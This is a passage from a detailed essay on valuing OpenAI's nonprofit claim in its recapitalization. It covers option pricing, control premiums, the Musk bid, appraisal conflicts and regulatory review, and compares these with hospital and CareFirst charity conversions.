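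OpenAI's critics have used estimates from the top of the range. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the real caps added up to about $272 billion. It also quotes a calculation based on the economist Anton Korinek's work, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. A 1 percent chance of that would by itself be worth $309 billion before discounting. The blogger calls the $30.9 trillion figure "deeply silly" as a basis for valuation, but maintains that most of OpenAI's possible profits lie in futures where it earns more than $1 trillion. That weaker claim is plausible for a company with such a wide range of outcomes, and it is enough for the argument, but an appraiser could not use it to decide whether the chance of such a future is 1 percent or 10 percent.

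The invented example leaves out discounting, which would hurt the nonprofit more than the investors because the nonprofit gets most of its money last. Suppose that in the bottom row the investors' money arrives after eight years on average and the nonprofit's after 20. Discounting at 10 percent a year would then cut the nonprofit's share of the total value from 69 percent to 42 percent.

It also leaves out dilution. If new investors raised the combined caps to $600 billion without making the lab more valuable, the nonprofit would receive nothing in the $500 billion outcome, and its share in the middle row would fall from 26 percent to 19 percent. But a lab raises money because it expects to become more valuable, so the nonprofit could gain or lose from a new round.

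Finally, the example ignores risk. It values a 1 percent chance of $4,550 billion at $45.5 billion, but few buyers would pay that much for it. A dollar might also buy the least in the outcomes that add the most to the estimate, if OpenAI is right to warn that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI.

### Treating the claim as an option

The nonprofit's claim resembles a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder of a call option gains only if the value rises above that price, just as the nonprofit gained mainly if profits rose above the caps. Uncertainty makes such a claim more valuable. With the same $450 billion cap, a lab certain to be worth $500 billion would pay the nonprofit $50 billion. If the lab instead had an even chance of being worth nothing or $1,000 billion, its average value would still be $500 billion, but the nonprofit's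 expected payment would rise to $275 billion.

The standard formula for pricing such an option, known as Black-Scholes, is:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the value of the option. S is the value of the whole lab today, K is the cap, T is the number of years until the payout, and r is now the interest rate on safe debt. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. σ is the volatility, which measures how widely the lab's value swings in a typical year.

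The table below is for another invented lab, worth $300 billion today, with a cap of $450 billion and a single payout in ten years. The interest rate is 4 percent. In the last column, the cap grows by 20 percent a year, the rate at which Microsoft's cap was to rise.

| Yearly volatility | Nonprofit's share, fixed cap | Nonprofit's share, rising cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | Under 1% |
| 40% | 47% | 9% |
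| 80% | 79% | 56% |

With the rising cap, the investors' limit reaches about $2,786 billion after ten years. An appraiser who overlooked the clause that raises the cap would put the nonprofit's claim at five times its correct value in the 40 percent row.

With the option formula, the appraiser doesn't have to estimate the chance of the best outcome, but does have to estimate volatility, which is almost as hard to observe. An appraiser can estimate a listed company's volatility from years of daily prices, but an unlisted lab has only occasional funding rounds and some private trading. The formula also assumes that value moves in many small steps, whereas much of an AI lab's hoped-for value depends on a few breakthroughs that may never come. Scenarios are therefore probably the better tool, since they at least let a regulator see the disputed guess about the chance of the best outcome. A careful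 appraiser would use both methods and publish a range.

### Control premiums and discounts

An appraiser should value the nonprofit's control separately. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* puts the usual control premium at 20 to 30 percent, though it can reach 70 percent. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was discussing with investors in early 2025, the premium would be $60 billion to $210 billion. The upper figures are probably too high. Those investors expected the nonprofit to give up its control, so their price may already have included part of the value of that control.

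The value of control also depends on the deal itself. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives the example of a lab worth $30 billion under nonprofit control and $100 billion without it. The extra $70 billion exists only if the nonprofit agrees to give up control. If the nonprofit owned the whole lab, it would lose nothing financially by accepting $30 billion, and a buyer could pay up to $100 billion without making a loss. A willing buyer and a willing seller could agree on any price in that range, so the definition of fair market value doesn't determine a single price, and the result depends on how hard the charity bargains.

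Lawyers disagree about whether a charity must be paid separately for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, told Transformer that a buyout need not include a payment for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the valuation. Loui and Jill Horwitz, also of UCLA, believed that the nonprofit must receive compensation for everything of value it loses, including control. Their view fits better with the principle that the whole charitable stake belongs to the public. But Blackistone's view points to a real risk of double counting, because a valuation that assumes the company is free of the nonprofit already includes the price of control.

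Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, doubted that anyone could price control over a lab that might build AGI. If AGI came within five years, he told Obsolete, it could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money, conceivably". An appraiser still has to give a finite figure, and a board that declines to estimate one is in effect accepting a figure it hasn't justified.

Appraisers also assign a lower value to shares that are hard to sell. SmartAsset, a personal finance site, describes the private market in Anthropic's shares before its public offering as limited, opaque and subject to the company's transfer restrictions. Buyers in such a market will pay less for a share than they would for an identical one on a stock exchange. A minority holder who cannot force the company to pay out profits faces a further discount, as the foundation of Hilton Head Hospital did.

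In a recapitalization, the appraiser has to apply these discounts to both sides. Suppose a nonprofit gives up a claim worth $100 billion before discounts, and its appraiser takes off 30 percent because the claim is hard to sell. The company then gives the nonprofit shares worth $70 billion before any discount. If those shares are equally hard to sell, the same 30 percent discount reduces their value to $49 billion, and the nonprofit has lost $21 billion because the appraiser discounted only the claim.

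Stout warns of a similar mistake in hospital deals. Boards often count the buyer's promise to invest in the hospital as part of the price, although the buyer will own whatever it builds. A lab's promise to spend on computing or safety research may be valuable, but it is not payment to the charity either.

### What a funding round measures

The headline valuation of a private company is usually the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. This is accurate only if all the shares carry the same rights. Different classes of share can sell at different prices even in the same funding round. Notice (2024), a firm that tracks private companies, compiled Anthropic's share prices from corporate filings. In the early 2024 round, two classes sold for about $30.00 a share and a third for about $27.00.

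OpenAI's October 2024 investors bought something very different from the nonprofit's claim. If OpenAI did not restructure within two years, they could demand their money back with 9 percent interest. If it did, they would hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit had no such protection if the restructuring failed, and it would lose its right to the profits above the caps if the restructuring succeeded. The $157 billion valuation reflected the value investors placed on their own terms, including the chance that the nonprofit would give up its rights.

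It can be unclear whose claims on a company a reported valuation includes. When OpenAI recapitalized in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion, thezvi first took that figure to exclude the nonprofit's share, but later corrected the post because the figure included it.

After the recapitalization, the share price became a much better guide to the stake's value because, according to OpenAI, all equity holders now own the same type of stock. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27 percent was worth around $135 billion, and Taylor, the Foundation's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's equity was worth about $130 billion. Both figures follow from the same $500 billion valuation. The $130 billion is therefore a price for the shares the Foundation received and doesn't measure the value of the rights it gave up.

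An appraiser would still have to value the Foundation's warrant as an option. The warrant brings more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The appraiser must therefore estimate the chance of extraordinary success, which also made the old claim hard to price.

### The choice of date

AI labs change in value so quickly that the date of an appraisal can matter more than the method. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, were discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion the following February, and had reached about $500 billion by October 2025. In May 2026 the company was considering a public offering at close to $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. A quarter of the company would have been worth $39 billion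 at the first valuation and about $250 billion at the last. Anthropic's valuation rose about 53-fold between its early 2024 round and May 2026. Prices in private trading can also move quickly between rounds. MSCI's *Private Company Insights* found that Anthropic's share price rose 29 percent in the 90 days to August 3, 2026.

Appraisers normally use only what people knew or could have known on the chosen date, so a later rise does not prove that an earlier price was unfair. The date matters even when a charity receives a percentage of the company instead of cash and so shares in any increase, because a claim above a cap is worth a larger percentage of the company as its value rises. With a $450 billion cap, the nonprofit's claim is worth 10 percent of a lab certain to be worth $500 billion, but 55 percent of one certain to be worth $1,000 billion. If negotiators settle the percentage early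 and the company's value doubles before the deal closes, the investors keep most of the gain unless someone reopens the terms. A charity should therefore insist on an appraisal close to the closing date.

### What Musk's bid showed

A competing offer can test an appraisal against what a buyer would actually pay. The IRS told GAO that hospitals could determine their market value more accurately by inviting public bids, but only four of the 14 hospitals did so. The highest bid does not always win. The Retreat Hospital accepted an offer $3 million below the highest one because the higher bidder could do little to address the hospital's weaknesses.

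OpenAI's nonprofit received the $97.4 billion bid from Musk's group without holding an auction, and Musk's lawyer said the group would match or exceed any higher offer. Press reports cited by Obsolete had put OpenAI's planned payment to the nonprofit at roughly $30 billion to $37.5 billion. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI would find it difficult to justify paying the nonprofit less than the bid after turning it down.

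OpenAI argued in its court filing that the offer was never serious. The letter contained no evidence of financing, and none of the investors had examined the company's books. The letter said the price was based partly on financial projections, but OpenAI had never given the bidders any. One backer, the fund manager Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and suggested on television that the aim was to get "discovery" and see inside OpenAI. OpenAI also traced the price to a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

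The more serious of these objections are the missing financing and the lack of any inspection, because fair market value assumes a buyer who knows the relevant facts and can complete the purchase. The source of the number proves little, since a buyer can choose a price as a joke and still pay it. OpenAI made these arguments during a bitter lawsuit with Musk, but his group could have answered them by showing that it had the money.

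Musk offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion. He may have wanted to obstruct the conversion, or he may have believed that the assets should not be for sale but that, if they were, the charity deserved the best price. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that Musk had to face OpenAI's claims, including the claim that the bid was a sham, according to Arab News' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*. The judge did not decide whether the bid was genuine. The 2026 verdict against Musk rested on procedural grounds, the National Law Review reported, so it did not put a price on the assets.

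Even a fully financed bid would have been weaker evidence of the stake's value than it seemed. In the scenario example, the nonprofit's expected payment reaches $97.4 billion when the chance of the best outcome is about 1.8 percent. A bidder who put that chance at 5 percent should have offered far more, and one who put it at zero should have offered far less. The bid could therefore have reflected one group's guess about an unknowable probability, combined with whatever the group would pay to take control of a competitor.

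OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14, 2025, after commissioning legal and financial analyses. The board was free to refuse, according to a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), and a nonprofit's directors have no duty to sell to the highest bidder. The nonprofit's mission justified refusing a rival, but the board still had to estimate what the nonprofit's claim on profits was worth before exchanging it for shares.

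## Who should do the appraisal

The value of OpenAI's nonprofit depended mostly on the chance of extraordinary profits, which nobody can observe. An appraiser of such a claim has a lot of freedom, and whoever hires and pays the appraiser can influence how the appraiser uses it. A charity or its regulator could turn to any of these:

| Who sets the value | What they know | Who pays | How it can go wrong |
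|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | The business from the inside | The nonprofit, if anyone | Managers steer the board toward the deal they want |
| An adviser the board hires | Inside information, plus experience of similar deals | The nonprofit, often with a large bonus if the deal closes | The adviser has a reason to approve the price |
| An appraiser the regulator hires | Whatever the parties hand over | The parties, through the regulator | The parties withhold information, or time runs out |
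| A court | The evidence each side presents | Each side pays its own experts | The judge decides the case without valuing anything |
| An open auction | What real buyers will pay | The seller, through its bankers | Too few bidders, or a seller who doesn't want the highest bid |

In practice these overlap. A board that hires an adviser may also invite bids, and a regulator may then check the result.

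### How the hospitals chose their appraisers

Thirteen of the 14 converting hospitals that GAO studied hired outside consultants to value them. Lloyd Noland Hospital in Alabama had its own staff do the valuation, then hired experts to confirm that the result was fair. Two hospitals paid for two separate valuations.

All three companies that bought the hospitals had hired some of the sellers' outside consultants for other work, though they told GAO that they had not used the sellers' appraisers to value these deals. A consultant who hopes for more work from a large hospital chain has a reason to avoid giving a high appraisal. GAO did not judge whether the hospitals sold for fair market value, so we can't tell whether these ties cost the charities money.

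Four hospitals invited public bids through a formal request for proposals. Nine others privately considered several possible buyers before asking one or more of them to bid. Jacksonville Hospital in Alabama considered only Quorum, the company that had managed it for eight years. Hilton Head Hospital accepted a lower bid partly because it preferred the bidder's finances and approach to patient care. Those may have been good reasons, but a board that never puts a price on such advantages can use them to justify almost any choice.

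GAO, which audits for Congress, had trouble getting evidence to check the figures, so local residents had little hope of seeing it. Only four of the eight hospitals that disclosed their valuation estimates documented them. Most buyers and sellers refused to hand over their full contracts, citing confidentiality agreements. Officials in the Virginia attorney general's office said they had reviewed three conversions but would not disclose what they had examined or concluded.

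Tennessee's attorney general went further than most. St. Francis Hospital had bought both its valuation and its fairness opinion from Cain Brothers, so the firm was checking its own work. The attorney general's review added a second fairness opinion from another firm, Mercer Capital. This was an improvement, although a second fairness opinion is not the same as a second valuation.

### Why a fairness opinion is weaker than a valuation

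A valuation estimates what something is worth, while a fairness opinion addresses only a price the parties have already agreed. An adviser can call that price fair if it falls within a reasonable range, without asking whether the charity could have got more.

The proposed sale of CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., shows how wide the range can be. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), which reviewed the deal, published the figures that CareFirst's investment bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, gave the board in November 2001. The bank valued CareFirst at $1.01 billion to $1.2 billion by comparison with public companies, $1.17 billion to $1.59 billion by comparison with similar mergers, and $1.2 billion to $1.525 billion by discounted cash flow. It then declared the agreed price of $1.3 billion fair. But $1.2 billion would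 have fallen within all three ranges and $1.5 billion within two, so the same analysis could have supported a fairness opinion at either price, even though the charity would have received $300 million more at the higher one.

The range for an AI lab is far wider. When experts can't say whether a nonprofit is owed $1 billion or $100 billion, as happened with OpenAI in 2024, an adviser could honestly call almost any price fair.

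CareFirst's bank also had a financial reason to approve the price. It would earn about $750,000 if the sale failed and $13 million if it closed, and the sale could not close without a favorable opinion. Its fee included a percentage of the price, and $13 million is 1 percent of the $1.3 billion price. At that rate, getting another $100 million for the charity would have earned the bank about $1 million more, while a failed sale would have cost it more than $12 million.

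The bank replied that it would not risk its reputation by giving a biased opinion. Consultants working for the regulator added that such fees were typical in investment banking and that courts had not struck them down. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, countered that managers usually recommend which bankers to hire, so a bank known for frustrating managers' plans might lose business too. Larsen had the better argument, at least for charities, whose beneficiaries cannot vote a deal down. A flat fee, payable whether or not the deal closes, would remove most of the problem.

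### The CareFirst sale

CareFirst had agreed to sell itself to WellPoint, a for-profit insurer that had grown out of another nonprofit, Blue Cross of California. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration, CareFirst invited only two companies to bid. In March 2001 WellPoint offered $1.2 billion, and Trigon, an insurer in neighboring Virginia, offered $1.3 billion. CareFirst's bankers told WellPoint that its price was too low, and WellPoint raised its bid twice, to $1.3 billion, but the bankers never asked Trigon for more. Trigon's executives testified that they would have paid more and that the bankers had rebuffed them when they asked whether they needed to raise their bid. CareFirst denied discouraging Trigon. CareFirst also turned away a third insurer, Anthem, which wanted to bid.

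CareFirst wanted the bids to be close. David Wolf, the executive leading the negotiations, conceded that similar prices would make it easier to choose between the bidders on other grounds. One banker wrote in his notes, "how do we go about not choosing the highest bidder". The board had apparently asked for a formal valuation but entered the bidding without one. It had only the bankers' informal advice that a reasonable price would be above $1 billion and that it should not expect $2 billion.

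William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, testified that the company was relying on the regulatory process to set its fair value. Larsen objected that a regulator's appraiser can catch a price that is too low but can't easily know how much a particular rival would pay for a foothold in the region. A vigorous auction might therefore bring in more than any appraiser's formula would produce. Anthem later bought Trigon, which suggests that at least one other company had wanted such a foothold.

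CareFirst's lawyers had advised the directors that they needed to get a fair price, not the highest one, and that they could also consider employees, policyholders and the public. Larsen did not insist that the directors take the highest bid, but he found their other reasons unconvincing. In March 2001 CareFirst's managers ranked Trigon ahead of WellPoint on two measures and behind it on none. A month later they put WellPoint ahead on most measures, with little explanation. Jews told the board that Trigon would cut up to 2,000 jobs, an estimate he extrapolated from experience without formal analysis.

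Larsen concluded that the executives' own interests explained the choice better. William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, believed that he should run the combined company, and Trigon would not agree. CareFirst also wanted the buyer to fund large bonuses for its executives. A Trigon executive testified that he had called the bonuses "greedy, stupid and illegal", though Wolf disputed that the executive had put it so strongly. WellPoint's chief executive also objected to the bonuses but testified that his company had to accept them to buy CareFirst. Larsen called them a "ransom". Top executives stood to make $119 million from the merger, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003).

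A buyer that pays the seller's managers could have paid that money to the charity instead. When the parties renegotiated in January 2003, WellPoint raised its price by $70 million, to $1.37 billion, and Larsen wrote that the increase reflected the removal of some bonuses. CareFirst's lawyers had earlier suggested paying bonuses only if the sale price beat a target chosen by the board before negotiations began, which would have given the executives a reason to push the price up. The board did not adopt the suggestion. Meanwhile, a lawyer who had represented Jews in his pay negotiations with CareFirst was meeting bidders at CareFirst's expense. The board's chairman testified that he had not known this.

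Maryland law let Larsen hire his own experts and charge WellPoint for them. He advertised the work, received ten proposals for the valuation and chose Blackstone, an investment firm. Another firm he had hired to study the effects on policyholders withdrew because of potential conflicts of interest. His agency heard more than 100 hours of testimony and requested over 85,000 pages of documents. The law also allowed the regulator to consider what CareFirst would be worth if it had shares that anyone could buy without restriction, plus any control premium. Under that approach, an appraiser has little reason to discount the value for the difficulty of selling a nonprofit.

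WellPoint's price fell outside Blackstone's final ranges. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Study of CareFirst and the Laws Affecting Nonprofit Health Service Plans* (2003) put the independent valuations at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, or $330 million to $430 million more than WellPoint's improved offer. WellPoint's banker criticized some of Blackstone's techniques but eventually agreed that he had used the same ones. Neither bidder had offered $1.7 billion, so the higher valuation remained an estimate.

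Larsen rejected the sale on March 5, 2003. He found that the flawed auction had not produced fair market value and that the original bonuses broke the state's ban on executives profiting from charitable assets. He found the "retention bonuses" that replaced them illegal too, because they did not pay for work at WellPoint. He also found that the directors had ignored CareFirst's mission of offering insurance at "minimum cost and expense". WellPoint had withheld pricing and underwriting information that his experts needed to judge how the sale would affect the public.

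WellPoint did not appeal, according to ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up On CareFirst Deal* (2003). Maryland's legislature then barred CareFirst from converting for five years and replaced its board. Washington's insurance commissioner ordered the company to ignore the Maryland law, as Capital News Service reported. A charity that operates in several places may have several regulators who disagree.

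Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) called Larsen's ruling the best model yet for other regulators. The group, a consumer organization, had advised some of the Maryland advocates, so its approval is not surprising. But it also pointed out that Larsen had considered what CareFirst's mission was worth to the community as well as what its business was worth to a buyer, and that point applies to OpenAI too. Blackstone could estimate only what the business was worth to a buyer, so even an excellent appraiser cannot decide whether a conversion should go ahead.

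### Auctions and courts in the OpenAI case

Larsen's argument for a vigorous auction is strong when a charity is selling everything for cash. OpenAI's nonprofit had good reason not to sell its control, but it might have auctioned a small, nonvoting part of its claim on future profits. That would have given appraisers a market price for the asset they found hardest to value. Buyers would probably have offered less if they feared that OpenAI might change the terms later, as it did when it let Microsoft's profit cap rise.

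A judge has no stake in a deal and can compel witnesses to testify. But the attorney general usually has to bring the case, and the judge must rely largely on experts chosen by the two sides. The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit ended without settling what the nonprofit's claim was worth. Courts are more useful for enforcing an agreement or ordering the release of documents.

### Who checked OpenAI's deal

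Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One of her three stated aims was to ensure that the deal treated the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement contains no estimate of what the nonprofit gave up or received, and she did not say whether Moelis had made one.

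California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had advisers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) mentions information that OpenAI gave to him "or his advisors", but it does not name them. It also does not show whether the nonprofit had its own financial adviser. It refers only to the advisers of "OpenAI", which it defines as the nonprofit together with its subsidiaries. This is a serious gap because every extra percentage point of the company that went to the nonprofit had to come from the other owners, so their interests in the exchange were opposed.

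In paragraph 22, Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying on OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. This is the usual language of a fairness opinion, but the word "or" weakens it. The 21 paragraphs before it deal with matters such as control, safety and access to technology, and none gives a value for the nonprofit's old rights or its new shares.

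In paragraph 28, Bonta added that he was "expressly and solely relying upon" OpenAI's information and representations. Taken literally, this means that his decision did not rest on any estimate by his own advisers. But his lawyers might have wanted that wording whatever his advisers had concluded, to protect him if OpenAI had withheld information. His agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no important facts, and he reserved all his rights, so he would have grounds to reopen the matter if, for example, OpenAI had concealed an unfavorable valuation. That protection would not help the charity if OpenAI had honestly given him an estimate that was too low.

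Larsen had a heavier burden in Maryland, where he could approve the CareFirst sale only if he found it to be in the public interest, and he had to make sure that the public received fair value. Bonta and Jennings announced only that they would not object. Their advisers may have done work as thorough as Blackstone's, but outsiders cannot check it from the two announcements.

The California Attorney General secured better terms for some later transactions, such as a change of control. Under paragraph 20, he can hire experts to review them and recover the reasonable cost from the nonprofit. But this means the nonprofit pays to have its own interests protected. Maryland charged the buyer, which is fairer when the buyer is seeking a good price.

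### Secrecy and disclosure

Two outside reviewers of GAO's draft report warned that public involvement could lower a hospital's value or expose its trade secrets. One of them preferred to leave the job to the attorney general, with an independent valuation. Secrecy can also help a charity negotiate, because buyers have little reason to offer $150 million if the charity announces that it would accept $100 million.

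Maryland's experience suggests that companies claim more secrecy than they need. CareFirst wanted to black out parts of its board minutes and its presentations to credit-rating agencies. Officials at the Maryland Insurance Administration reviewed the proposed redactions page by page. They decided that most of the information was either available elsewhere or the kind that public companies already disclose, and that releasing it would help the public understand the deal.

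Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion*, a guide for community groups, describes two similar rulings. In 1997 a hearing officer in Colorado ordered the release of most of the documents on a Blue Cross conversion. He accepted that some information needed protection, but wrote that this "must be carefully balanced against the public's right to be informed". In New Jersey, a for-profit company bought a large nonprofit health plan without any public notice, although the attorney general took part in the approval. Community groups sued for the documents and won in 1998, but the deal had already closed and it was too late to use them to argue for a better price.

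An AI lab has stronger reasons for secrecy than an insurer. Its forecasts may reveal when it expects to release new models or how much computing power it plans to buy. But an appraiser could publish the method, the discount rate, the assumed chance of extraordinary profits and the resulting range of values. A competitor could not learn how to build a model from any of these.

The bargaining argument is also weaker in a recapitalization than in an auction. A seller at auction wants to keep its lowest acceptable price from outside bidders, but OpenAI's nonprofit was dividing a company with investors and employees, many of whom already knew far more about it than the public did. Even if the nonprofit needed privacy during the negotiations, it could have released a valuation after the parties agreed on terms and before the attorneys general made their decisions.

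### The model act and what it leaves out

The two consumer groups that drafted the model conversion act in the 1990s were Community Catalyst and Consumers Union. Besides requiring a charitable trust equal to the nonprofit's full value, the act would set these rules, as GAO summarizes it:

- The attorney general must receive notice 90 days before the deal and hold a public meeting within 45 days of that notice.
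- The public must have free access to all records of the transaction.
- The attorney general can demand further information and summon witnesses.
- The attorney general must find that the nonprofit arranged the deal with due care and that no private party gains a financial advantage from it.
- The charity that receives the money must be completely independent of the for-profit company.

OpenAI could not have met the last requirement, since its nonprofit and company have overlapping boards and the nonprofit controls the company. Strict separation would have protected the grants program from the company's influence, but also ended the control that mattered most to the mission. The rule makes more sense for a hospital charity that has sold its hospital.

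The act also generally gives the attorney general 90 days from the first notice to decide. Larsen's review took almost 14 months and Jennings's took more than a year. A regulator who had to value an AI lab in 90 days would probably rely on the lab's own figures.

GAO's summary of the act does not mention an independent valuation. According to the summary, the attorney general can charge the parties only for public notice and access to records. In a 1997 resolution, the National Association of Attorneys General called for a valuation by an independent expert and for attorneys general to recover the cost of their reviews from the parties. Consumer Reports recommends that regulators also check an appraiser's past, present and future ties to everyone in the deal, and release the valuation before the public hearing.

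The regulator should choose the appraiser and write the appraiser's instructions, and the company should pay a flat fee that doesn't depend on the result. These rules would come close to what Maryland did, which is the best available approach for an AI lab. For OpenAI, the instructions would have included valuing the nonprofit's old rights and its new shares on the same date, with the same discounts and the same assumed chance of extraordinary profits.

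## Were converting charities underpaid?

CareFirst's regulator concluded that the proposed price was hundreds of millions of dollars too low. Whether other charities were underpaid depends a good deal on what they sold. Economists who studied hospital sales in the 1980s and 1990s found little sign that for-profit buyers got bargains. Consumer groups studied health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that cover care by particular doctors for a flat fee. They found some that had converted for a small fraction of their stock market value a year or two later. Both findings are probably right, and an AI lab has more in common with HMOs than with hospitals.

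### Ten hospitals in the Carolinas

Sloan and colleagues chose ten deals from 1981 to 1997 that covered the main types of conversion, and spent two days interviewing people at each hospital. They counted everything the buyer paid or promised to pay, then projected the hospital's cash flows over 30 years or the length of the lease. They started each projection from the hospital's recent cash flow and applied patterns they had found in the profits of Tennessee hospitals. The table compares the resulting yearly returns with each buyer's cost of capital, the average return its lenders and shareholders require. All figures are after inflation.

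| Hospital and year | Buyer or operator | Yearly return | Cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont, 1981 | For-profit company | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| Upstate, 1984 | For-profit company | 6.7% | 7.6% or 8.2% |
| Hilton Head, 1995 | For-profit company | −1.8% | 6.8% |
| Byerly, 1995 | For-profit company | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Providence, 1995 | For-profit company (half share) | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Cape Fear, 1996 | For-profit company | 0.6% | 5.9% |
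| Mary Black, 1996 | For-profit company | −0.5% | 6.3% |
| Wake County, 1997 | New nonprofit | 253% | 4.7% |
| Cleveland Regional, 1997 | Public hospital authority | 196% | 5.0% |
| Roanoke/Chowan, 1997 | Public hospital | −4.2% | 4.6% |

Piedmont, Upstate and Wake County had belonged to county governments, and the other seven were charities. Upstate's return was below both of the researchers' figures for its cost of capital.

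Five of the seven for-profit buyers earned less than their cost of capital, so by this test they paid too much. If each hospital produced the same amount of cash every year for 30 years and was then worthless, Providence's buyer would have paid about 15 percent too little, and Hilton Head's buyer would have paid about three times what the hospital was worth.

Four of the five charity hospitals sold to companies show returns below 2 percent, but an experienced hospital chain is unlikely to have made a mistake that large. The projections were probably too pessimistic. They left out a retirement community for 40,000 people that developers were planning near Hilton Head, and the insurance contracts that Cape Fear won back after its sale. Piedmont and Upstate, the only two hospitals with actual post-sale results, had returns fairly close to the cost of capital.

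Still, the researchers also ran a test that should have exposed large bargains, in which they assumed that the new owners would cut expenses by a further 20 percent. Hilton Head's return rose to 4.6 percent and Mary Black's to 6.2 percent, but none of the four low returns exceeded the cost of capital. I put little weight on the finding that buyers overpaid, but the study is reasonable evidence that they did not pay far too little.

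The researchers also cited a trade magazine's account of GAO's study as evidence that most buyers had overpaid, although GAO had cautioned against that conclusion.

A price can pass this test and still be lower than the charity could have got. In two of the five sales by charities to companies, people involved said the community had turned down the best financial offer in favor of a buyer that promised more stability. The buyers may also have wanted to enter a new market, a benefit the researchers did not count in the return. If so, the hospital was worth more to the buyer than the projections showed, and the charity might have bargained for some of the difference.

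Sloan, Conover and Ostermann (2003), in *Rates of return from hospital conversions*, applied the same kind of test to purchases of US hospitals since the mid-1980s. They asked whether for-profit buyers could get hospitals at below-market prices, and compared each buyer's return with the cost of capital for all for-profit hospitals in the year of the deal. An industry-wide figure makes deals easier to compare, but it is too low for an unusually risky hospital, whose buyer could fairly demand a higher return. Related work by Sloan and others covered about 20 cases and found no evidence of low prices, according to Gertler and Kuan (2004), in *Are Nonprofits Efficient?*

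Another way to look for bargains is an event study, which measures how the buyer's share price moves when it announces a deal. *Abnormal returns and the regulation of nonprofit hospital sales and conversions* (Leone, Van Horn and Wedig, 2005) used this method for hospitals. If a company buys a hospital for $30 million less than it is worth, and investors realize this, the company's total share value should rise by about $30 million more than expected from the market's movement that day. Researchers don't have to forecast decades of profits, but they can easily miss the effect. For a hospital chain worth $10 billion, $30 million is 0.3 percent, less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

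### A comparison of 135 sales

Paul Gertler and Jennifer Kuan, economists at Berkeley and Stanford, compared prices directly, using an investment bank's data on 135 hospital sales between 1990 and 2000. The accounts of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals were adjusted to match. The sales averaged $72.4 million, close to the $69.4 million average for all 1,361 US hospital sales from 1995 to 1999.

For-profit buyers paid about $1.27 for each dollar of a hospital's assets when the seller was another for-profit, but only about 80 cents when the seller was a charity. (Gertler and Kuan give the second figure as 58 cents in their text, but their table of averages shows that this is what nonprofit buyers paid.) The gap alone does not prove that charities got a bad price, because a hospital's assets are worth more to a buyer if they earn more.

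The economists therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The regression predicts a hospital's price per dollar of assets from its earnings per dollar of assets, the year of the sale, and the type of buyer and seller. In effect, it compares a charity with a for-profit hospital that was equally profitable and sold in the same year. For-profit buyers paid about 7.5 percent less for the charity, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

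Gertler and Kuan found no clear discount, but they could easily have missed one worth $10 million or $20 million a hospital. With the usual 95 percent margin of error, charity hospitals could have sold for anything from about 33 percent less to 28 percent more than equivalent for-profit hospitals. The average charity hospital sold to a for-profit buyer fetched $61 million, so an equivalent for-profit hospital might have fetched between $48 million and $91 million.

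It is also unclear what closed the gap. The economists attribute it to the charities' weaker profits, but the averages show earnings of about 12 cents per dollar of assets at the charities and 13 cents at the for-profit hospitals. By their own estimate, a difference that small would change the price by only about 4 percent. The rest of the change may come from the years in which the hospitals were sold, or from small, very profitable for-profit hospitals that count for little in the averages.

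Gertler and Kuan also tested whether the market for hospitals was competitive. Under a standard economic theory, prices in a competitive market should rise in proportion to assets, so that a hospital with twice the assets sells for twice as much. They found almost exactly that. But the test can't rule out a discount that applied to all charities alike. If every charity had sold for 30 percent less than it was worth, a hospital with twice the assets would still have sold for twice as much.

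Their argument about efficiency has a similar weakness. They reasoned that if charities were badly run, competing buyers would pay extra for them, expecting to raise profits after the sale. They found no extra payment and concluded that the charities were run as efficiently as for-profit hospitals. But Sloan and colleagues found that, on one measure, the profit margins of Tennessee charity hospitals rose by about 5 percentage points after they converted. If buyers expected that improvement, they may have kept the gain instead of paying the charities for part of it.

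### Discounts for other nonprofits

The clearest discounts in the hospital studies went to nonprofit buyers. Gertler and Kuan found that when one nonprofit bought another, it paid 43 percent less than a for-profit buyer would have paid for a similar for-profit hospital. The average price in these 24 sales was $48 million, so the estimate implies that sellers gave up about $36 million each on average. Nonprofits that sold to other nonprofits had about the same earnings, assets and debts as those that sold to for-profit buyers, so they were probably not failing hospitals that nobody else wanted.

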